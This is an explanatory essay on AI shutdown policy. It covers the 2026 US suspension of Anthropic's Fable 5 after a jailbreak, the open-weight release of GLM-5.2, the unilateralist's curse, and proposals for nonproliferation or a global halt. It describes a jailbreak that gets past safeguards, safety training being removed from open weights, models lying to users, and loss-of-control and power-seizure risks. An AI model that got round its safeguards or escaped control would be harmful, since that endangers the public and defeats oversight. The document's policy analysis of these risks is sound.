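# Access to advanced AI by irresponsible actors, and groups that would refuse to shut systems down

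## What shutting an AI system down requires

Developers and governments can pause an AI system, withdraw it or stop building its successors, but only where they control it. Capable systems also reach people, companies and states that care little about safety or would ignore a call to shut down. People who work on AI policy disagree about what follows from that, and much of their disagreement is about who holds a system, who can copy it, and who has to agree before it stops. In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

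### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harmful use. Its filters redirected many questions about cyberattacks and biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security holes in software. Within two days researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, and the government had acted by the next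 evening.

The two sides give different accounts of the next day. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said that the government issued a formal order after it tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, went further, saying that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), people close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release without hearing an objection, and then got a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Nobody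 outside those calls can determine who was being unreasonable. In both accounts, officials wanted the models taken down by mid-afternoon, and the models were still running.

So the Commerce Department turned to export law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available.

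Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). On 30 June, which Axios counted as 18 days after the shutdown (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), the department lifted the controls, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

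Accounts differed on whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's findings, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom it had shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and that such a letter needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

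### Weights, and who holds them

One letter to one company could do all this because of what a model physically is. Developers train a model by running a program that works through an enormous quantity of text and other data. At each step, the program slightly adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, so that the model's next prediction is a little better. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, trained GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, on 28.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training at that scale takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model.

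Running a model is separate from training it, and each use takes very little compute by comparison. A computer loads the trained weights, receives a request and calculates a reply. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can do this without asking the developer, and can also change how the model behaves by training it further.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closed models, which means that Anthropic keeps the weights and others use the models only through a service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back without ever seeing the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out that an export control on the weights alone would therefore not have affected ordinary users. The government had to restrict access instead. Because every request passes through a service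 that Anthropic or one of its hosts controls, Anthropic could end access in an evening. It could also put a new filter in front of the same weights and restore access, which is how the episode ended.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the opposite way within days of the suspension. It opened the model to paying subscribers on 13 June and on 16 June published the weights for anyone to download, run and change, which makes it an open-weight model. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, put the download at 1.51 terabytes, small enough for an ordinary external hard drive, and by the following day found nine providers offering the model. Running it requires a server with several data-centre chips, so a company can do much more with the file than a hobbyist can. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, links to two download sites and lists software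 for running the models locally and training them further. The licence sets almost no conditions, and Z.ai advertises "no regional limits, technical access without borders" on the model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*.

If somebody found in GLM-5.2 what Amazon found in Fable 5, a government could not stop the model's use by writing to one company. Z.ai could close its own service, and other providers could close theirs if their governments cared, but the downloaded copies would keep working. Park writes in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* that the Chinese government is considering limits on open release, but even Beijing could apply them only to future models.

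The UK government's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 only months behind the best closed models at cyberattack tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists abilities that a developer permanently loses by publishing a model's weights, including detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. A developer can still train a model to decline harmful requests before release, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The institute also credits open weights with letting users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks, and build on something that no provider can later change or take away. On 13 June, that last benefit would have appealed strongly to a firm that had just built Fable 5 into its products, but it also means that a dangerous open-weight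 model can't be withdrawn.

### Withdrawal, recall and halt

"Shutting down" an AI system can mean three quite different things.

Withdrawal ends access to a model that its developer or host still controls. The June suspension was entirely a withdrawal. Withdrawal requires cooperation from the developer and any cloud company that hosts the model; Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 separately on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the developer is unwilling, a government needs a law to compel it, and in June the legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which the Commerce Department had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, though Rozenshtein thought the government's legal theory was at least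 plausible. Anthropic objected publicly but complied in under five hours, without waiting for the legal question to be settled. In the best-known case of a successful shutdown, therefore, a single company held every known copy and chose to obey an order that a court might have thrown out.

Recall is much more demanding because it means removing or disabling every copy of a model, including copies that other people hold. Anthropic protested against "recalling a commercial model" when referring to Fable 5, but this was not a true recall, since its customers held no copies. A true recall needs every holder to cooperate, or someone able to force them, and nobody keeps a list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model. The same problem arises when a thief has copied the weights of a closed model.

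Google's open-weight model Gemma is a small example of how withdrawing a model can fall short of shutting it down. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated fake links to fabricated news articles, and her office told VentureBeat that AI companies should shut models down until they could control them. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but developers could still use it through Google's programming interface and anyone could still download it, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

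A halt stops the development of more capable models, whether or not existing ones keep running. Lutnick's letter did not order one. Anthropic could still train new models, though its foreign staff were locked out of its best existing ones. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball speculated that some people who fear AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. Any single company can decide to halt, but its rivals carry on, as Z.ai did when it opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the day after Anthropic disabled Fable 5. Stopping progress at the frontier requires the cooperation of every developer able to train frontier models, or of the governments and chip suppliers those developers depend on. Even then, a halt would not affect models already in circulation.

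### Who counts as irresponsible

In this debate, an irresponsible actor is a person, firm, group or state that can run or build advanced AI and is hostile, careless or unwilling to accept safety limits. A refuser is an actor that could shut a system down or stop building one, but will not when asked or ordered to. Many irresponsible actors would never become refusers, because nobody would know to ask them to stop.

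Hostile actors want to do harm or to profit from it. Danny Jenkins of the security company ThreatLocker told Herrera and Nolan that "criminals don't care whether they're allowed to export something". The only protections against such people are keeping the system away from them and having good defences. A careless actor might be a firm that downloads a model, strips out the safeguards because they get in the way, and connects the model to its own network. The firm means no harm and might well stop if somebody explained the danger.

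Competition leads some people who understand the danger to act irresponsibly. A developer may believe that its product needs more testing but ship it anyway because a rival will ship next week. It might gladly stop if the rival stopped too. Sacks, as quoted by Rozenshtein, accused Anthropic of something close to this when he said it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Other actors are beyond the reach of the law that someone wants to apply. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights in line with Chinese rules has no legal duty to the US Commerce Department, though it may be as careful as any laboratory in California.

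Whether an actor is "responsible" is a judgement, and people who know the facts disagree about it. Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than its rivals. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, after it had asked for guarantees that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe saw the American government as the hazard. In remarks reported by Nolan, he said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* presents the free release of GLM-5.2 as an achievement, while AISI regards open release of any model with dangerous capabilities as a persistent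 and irreversible risk.

### The worry, and four answers to it

The worry that drives the whole debate has four steps.

1. Some AI systems can do serious damage, or soon will, either through the people who use them or by acting in ways that nobody intended.
2. A careful developer or government that sees the danger can withdraw the system or stop building the next one.
3. Other actors get comparable systems anyway, because somebody publishes the weights, steals them, trains a new model on the answers of the old one (a technique called distillation), or builds an equal model independently.
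4. Some of those actors will not stop, and nobody can make them.

If all of this holds, restraint by careful people delays the damage but doesn't prevent it, and may let whoever is least inclined to use the lead well take it. The length of the delay and how people use it both matter a great deal.

There are four competing positions on how to respond. Some people want to keep the most capable systems in few hands, with developers guarding the weights and governments helping to decide who gets access, much as happened with Mythos 5. Supporters of a halt want a binding agreement among all countries to stop developing more capable models, because they do not believe that anyone can yet build such systems safely. Advocates of broad access fear concentrated control more than wide use, and want researchers, defenders and smaller countries to have the same tools as everyone else. Others expect dangerous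 capabilities to spread sooner or later, and want to use the time before then to repair software and strengthen defences. An administration official told Axios that the government needed a few weeks of locked-down models for the same purpose.

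## The case for keeping the most capable systems in few hands

People who want the most capable AI systems to stay in few hands often worry about how many people would hold them, and have no objection to most of the people they would exclude. Any one holder of a model's weights can publish them, so each additional holder makes publication more likely, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

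### How the most optimistic holder decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one thinks it would help people prepare defences and mentions it at a conference. None of the scientists is selfish or malicious, but the most optimistic one has made the decision for everyone.

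In one real case, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one of them, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose each of *N* actors estimates the value of releasing something, with some random error, and releases it if the estimate is positive. When a release would do more harm than good, each actor has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one actor releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

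If 20 developers each hold a model that would do net harm if published, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it and publishing it, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one publishes. With five developers the figure would be 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%, even though each developer's chance of misjudging stays at 5%.

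Whether a release happens depends on the highest of the 20 estimates, which gets further above the truth as the group grows. This is an exception to the usual pattern of larger groups making better judgements, although the average of the estimates would still be more reliable than any one of them. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay.

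Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied the argument to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They imagine a research team that publishes a system with biological skills because it could speed up research and save lives. The least risk-averse team determines whether the system is released, even if every other team thinks the risk is too great, and nobody can reverse the release once someone has used the system to develop a weapon.

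### Shared judgements and deference

The 64% figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers judge independently and act alone. Real developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and run many of the same tests. They can also agree to wait for one another. The table shows the results for the 20 developers under different assumptions, with each developer's chance of error kept at 5%.

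| How the 20 developers judge and act | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, anyone may release | 64% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5, anyone may release | 34% |
| Five groups of four, each group judging as one | 23% |
| All share a single judgement | 5% |
| Independent errors, two must favour release | 26% |
| Independent errors, three must favour release | 8% |
| Independent errors, a majority must favour release | Less than one in a billion |

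The second row assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Correlation lowers the risk because developers who make mistakes tend to make them together, so there are fewer separate occasions for a mistake. It doesn't improve any developer's judgement. If all 20 rely on one flawed safety test, the chance that their shared judgement is mistaken could be well above 5%.

Deference reduces the risk far more. The tiny number in the last row shouldn't be taken literally, since it assumes that errors are independent and that everyone obeys the vote, but requiring just one second opinion cuts the risk by more than half. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" under which well-meaning actors make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information, set a higher threshold for acting in case they are too optimistic, or leave the decision to the group. Almost any rule that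 gives the decision to one party helps, even an arbitrary one such as letting the tallest person decide. A more sensible approach is to wait for agreement, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines. They reached agreement at the Asilomar conference the next year.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that sufficiently rational people can reduce the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other. A scientist who favours publishing should notice that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and that the others' silence would be evidence that they saw a problem. But if everyone reasons this way and always stays silent, their silence is no longer evidence of a problem. In the stable outcome, each scientist who favours publishing does so only some of the time.

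In the essay's example, 15 scientists start with an open mind, form impressions that are right 75% of the time, and regard both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Each scientist with a favourable impression then publishes with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows a first impression, but a beneficial paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote gets the answer wrong less than 2% of the time in either direction, so conferring is still much better than each scientist deciding alone.

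Deference has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that the vote might include outsiders, which is awkward for anyone who wants a few AI developers to settle things among themselves. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* remarks that people bring up the curse "especially when they want to keep someone else from doing something". That warning is fair, because a company that already has a powerful model can easily find a principle to justify keeping others from having one.

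Existing institutions also provide much of the protection needed against the unilateralist's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong points out that a researcher who finds a promising but possibly toxic drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. This still seems right for open weights, since nobody can recall a published file if later testing finds a danger.

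An actor who won't defer is a harder problem. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each alter the climate. Four agree to hold a vote and abide by it, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A norm of deference doesn't restrain a refuser like this, so people who take refusers seriously tend to shift from asking actors for restraint to limiting how many can act.

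### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom made a broader argument for limits in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

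Nick Bostrom's main illustration in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the imagined world, banning the research would only delay the discovery, and confiscating all the glass would be hopeless. People would keep destroying cities until somebody found a way to watch everyone, or until too little of society remained for anyone to build a bomb.

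Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wanting to cause destruction. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

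He distinguishes four ways for the world to be vulnerable:

- Type-1, or "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about.
- Type-2a, or "safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a hugely destructive capability, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- Type-2b, or "worse global warming": a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and the total is ruinous.
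- Type-0, or "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they expect it to be safe.

Keeping AI in few hands mainly addresses what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology makes it easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many such people a given technology would require, and for the worst technologies one would be enough. Denying them the technology therefore looks more promising than changing their minds. Bostrom thinks AI might also produce a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have both the means and the incentive to cause mass destruction. Restricting access helps much less there, because the states racing each other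 would be among the few that still had the technology.

The choice between closed and open-weight models resembles one in his advice on biology. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. Publishing a model's weights is more like giving everyone the machine, whereas the developer of a closed model, like the monitored companies, can see what customers request and refuse them.

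Bostrom regards restricting access as a partial measure, because it works against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already widely available. He argues that a general defence would need extremely effective policing to stop people before they act, and global governance strong enough to bind states.

To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they come in and pass suspicious scenes to human officers. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom also argues that governments might need to build it before they see a specific danger, because the warning could come only days or hours ahead.

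Bostrom himself raises the objection that such surveillance and world government could be catastrophic. The surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A bad ideology could take over a world government, and no rival would be left to show a better way. He says the hypothesis counts in favour of surveillance and world government, but he does not say whether it outweighs these dangers.

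Critics have disputed other steps in the argument. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want destruction, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to contain. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth, but a novel is weak evidence. By Bostrom's own reasoning, if halving the group lowers the risk only slightly, doubling it should raise the risk only slightly. Ćirković argues more convincingly that governments could map which lines of research lead towards dangerous technologies and steer away early, instead of waiting for a black ball and then policing everyone. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the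 world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

Supporters of restricting AI can accept most of these criticisms. Monitoring a few companies and their data centers is far less intrusive than monitoring eight billion people, and if it works, it removes one of the reasons for mass surveillance.

### Three levers of nonproliferation

The most detailed policy version of this case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a national strategy with three parts: nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities from reaching more actors; economic and military competitiveness; and deterrence, in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. The nonproliferation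 chapter is mainly about "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and sets out three levers.

The first proposal is compute security. Governments would track every advanced AI chip and prevent smuggling by licensing sales, inspecting data centres and using chips that can disable themselves in the wrong country. The aim is to deny rogue actors the computing power to train powerful models or run them at scale.

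Information security means keeping the model weights and the most important research ideas from leaking. Hackers could steal them, and employees may sell secrets, give in to pressure from a foreign government, or publish the weights because they believe everyone should have them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to limit which staff can access the weights, and governments to help with vetting and share intelligence about threats. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

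*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't try to secure AI companies' secrets against the strongest states. It argues that doing so would take years and drive away much of the workforce, since a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. It would accept that a rival superpower may steal a model, and concentrate on stopping terrorists and insiders who want to publish one. This goal is surprisingly modest for a strategy modelled on nuclear weapons, since it accepts that China may be among the few with access to the most capable systems.

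The third lever, called AI security, covers the safeguards that AI companies put on systems the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and build in mechanisms that interrupt it when it starts processing material about weapons. They also check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a good reason can get help that an anonymous account cannot. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody misused its model to cause a disaster. Each safeguard has weaknesses, but an attacker has to get past all of them. In June, Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos 5 looked much like this lever, and the jailbreak of Fable 5 exposed a weakness in such safeguards.

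The controls on access depend on each other. A company's safeguards protect nobody if someone steals the model's weights, and keeping the weights secret does little good if a hostile group has enough chips to train an equivalent model.

### How far the comparison with fissile material holds

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The comparison is good in several respects. Chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, and training a powerful model takes many of them. They report a correlation above 95% between existing models' training compute and their performance on standard tests. They also point out that bitter rivals have cooperated over dangerous materials. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

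Each new bomb requires more uranium, whereas a developer needs to train a model only once. After that, copies of the weights cost almost nothing, as with GLM-5.2. When the *Progressive* magazine explained how the hydrogen bomb works in 1979, its readers still had no plutonium. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

How many chips an irresponsible actor needs depends on the purpose. Running thousands of copies of a system to attack many computer networks at once takes a lot of hardware, and chip controls can limit that. Getting one set of instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory mistakes takes very little hardware. A terrorist group could rent the computing power, or borrow it from a member's employer, without alerting anyone who tracks large chip shipments.

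Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this difference and compare weights instead to a bioweapon "cookbook" that nobody can withdraw once it is public. They think that publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower. The uranium comparison therefore works for training new models and running them at large scale, but controlling access to an existing model depends on keeping its weights secret.

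### Amodei's position in July 2026

In July 2026, companies publicly disagreed over this argument. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and by 27 July anyone could download its weights. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter against curbs on open models, but Anthropic did not.

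On the same Monday, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression of its own people. This fear doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His secondary fear is that powerful models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or won't behave as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, because developers can't easily put guardrails on such models, monitor their use or withdraw them.

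He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither danger, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds. He believes that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.
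2. It should act against distillation on an industrial scale. He thinks that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though it can't put them level or ahead.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, covering cyberattacks, biology and whether a model behaves as intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

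He added that the testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.

The month before, Amodei had described a testing regime in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which compared frontier models to aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute, and the government could block a release over unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The law would have to protect developers from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but that lawmakers shouldn't act prematurely.

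Critics think these policies suit Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that supporters of open AI blamed Anthropic in particular for pushing the Trump administration towards closed models. Amodei's statement followed criticism from Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, which had signed the letter (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, noted that Anthropic was the only major laboratory missing from the letter, although it had made much the same case in June when the government pulled one of Anthropic's models.

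Amodei agreed that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this "has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban is some evidence for that, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because each of his three measures could also help Anthropic. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and action against distillation makes Anthropic's models harder to imitate. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but open-weight developers may find it harder to pass, since other people can remove their models' safeguards after release. For the most capable models, a test that covers what happens once safeguards are removed could work much like a ban on open weights, even if nobody intends one. Amodei says only that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research that may make them safer.

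People on the other side have interests too. Nvidia, which signed the letter, makes the chips that Amodei doesn't want sold to China. If someone profits from a claim, that is a good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show whether China could catch up without American chips or whether a model could help someone start a pandemic.

### What the position has to assume

The case for keeping the most capable systems in few hands depends on a long enough lag between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in some other class of model, such as open-weight ones. If Amodei is right that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, guarding an American model's weights gives defenders about that long before somebody else can publish something comparable. A few months could be useful if defenders spend them repairing software,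 but would help much less against a biological attack, where Amodei himself expects defences to take years. Supporters who want a longer delay have to believe that chip controls and action against distillation will widen the gap, or that China will agree to limits of its own.

They also have to assume that the controls reach the right people. In the earlier example, 20 developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly publishing a harmful model. If a policy stops 15 of them and leaves five average ones, the risk of at least one such release falls from 64% to 23%. But rules most easily restrain law-abiding developers. If the remaining five are the careless ones, with a 20% chance each, the risk is 67%, slightly above the original 64%. A policy that restrains only responsible developers may therefore achieve very little.

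The case depends just as much on two assumptions about harm, that a single dangerous release could cause a disaster and that it would help attackers more than defenders. Amodei finds this plausible for biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines take far longer to make and distribute. He also says that testing should settle the question. Software may differ, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses.

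Finally, the case for restriction depends on the few who keep these systems being safer holders than the many who go without. Amodei warns in his June essay that powerful AI could enable a surprise seizure of power, and that a government could use an automated army to carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. Supporters of restriction disagree about whom to trust with this power. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave advanced AI with rival superpowers and rely on each to deter the others, while Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

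## The case for a halt that binds every country

Restricting advanced AI to a few actors helps only if they can control it. Supporters of a worldwide halt think nobody could control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, if companies built it with anything like today's methods. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be as deadly if a careful laboratory built it as if a reckless one did, so every country has to stop until somebody knows how to build one safely.

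Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have worked out this position in detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on course to solve the problem in time. Nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand or can reliably tell from its weights how it will act in a new situation. Companies still can't solve much easier problems, such as stopping jailbreaks or keeping their models from lying to users. MIRI believes extinction is the likely result, but the case for a halt doesn't depend on that view. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable in any other field, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least that chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform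 humans at everything.

### What a halt by some countries would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping has the same problem. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its rival keeps its old pace. If the leader stops, the rival catches up after six months. If the leader continues at half speed, the rival needs 12 months, but the leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, the leader has delayed its own progress by six months when the rival catches up. In general, a leader that is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed keeps its lead for *L*/(1 − *s*) months,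 and the total delay is always *L* months.

However, the rival may not keep its old pace. If Amodei is right that Chinese developers stay close partly through distillation but can't use it to catch up, their progress would slow when American progress did, and they would need more than six months to close the gap during a pause. Catching up would also not itself be the catastrophe, since Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long anyone would need to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

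### A global off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separate the ability to stop from the decision to stop. They call the ability an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries jointly restrict dangerous AI work whenever they chose. A halt would come later, if governments wanted one, and would cover both the development and use of frontier systems. It would last until researchers had good reason to think progress could safely resume, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher think people who doubt the danger should still want the switch, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

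Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others and rate the risk of four kinds of disaster under each. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
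| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project would keep the risk of misuse low because one government would hold the models, but that government would have to win a race without starting a war or losing control of what it built. Barnett and Scher expect companies under light regulation to publish the weights of highly capable models, which makes that scenario the worst for misuse. The sabotage scenario, which resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would stay stable.

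These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they favour the halt because they apply to a world where it is already in force. The chance of bringing it into force is addressed only by the phrase "difficult to implement" in a list of drawbacks.

### The draft agreement

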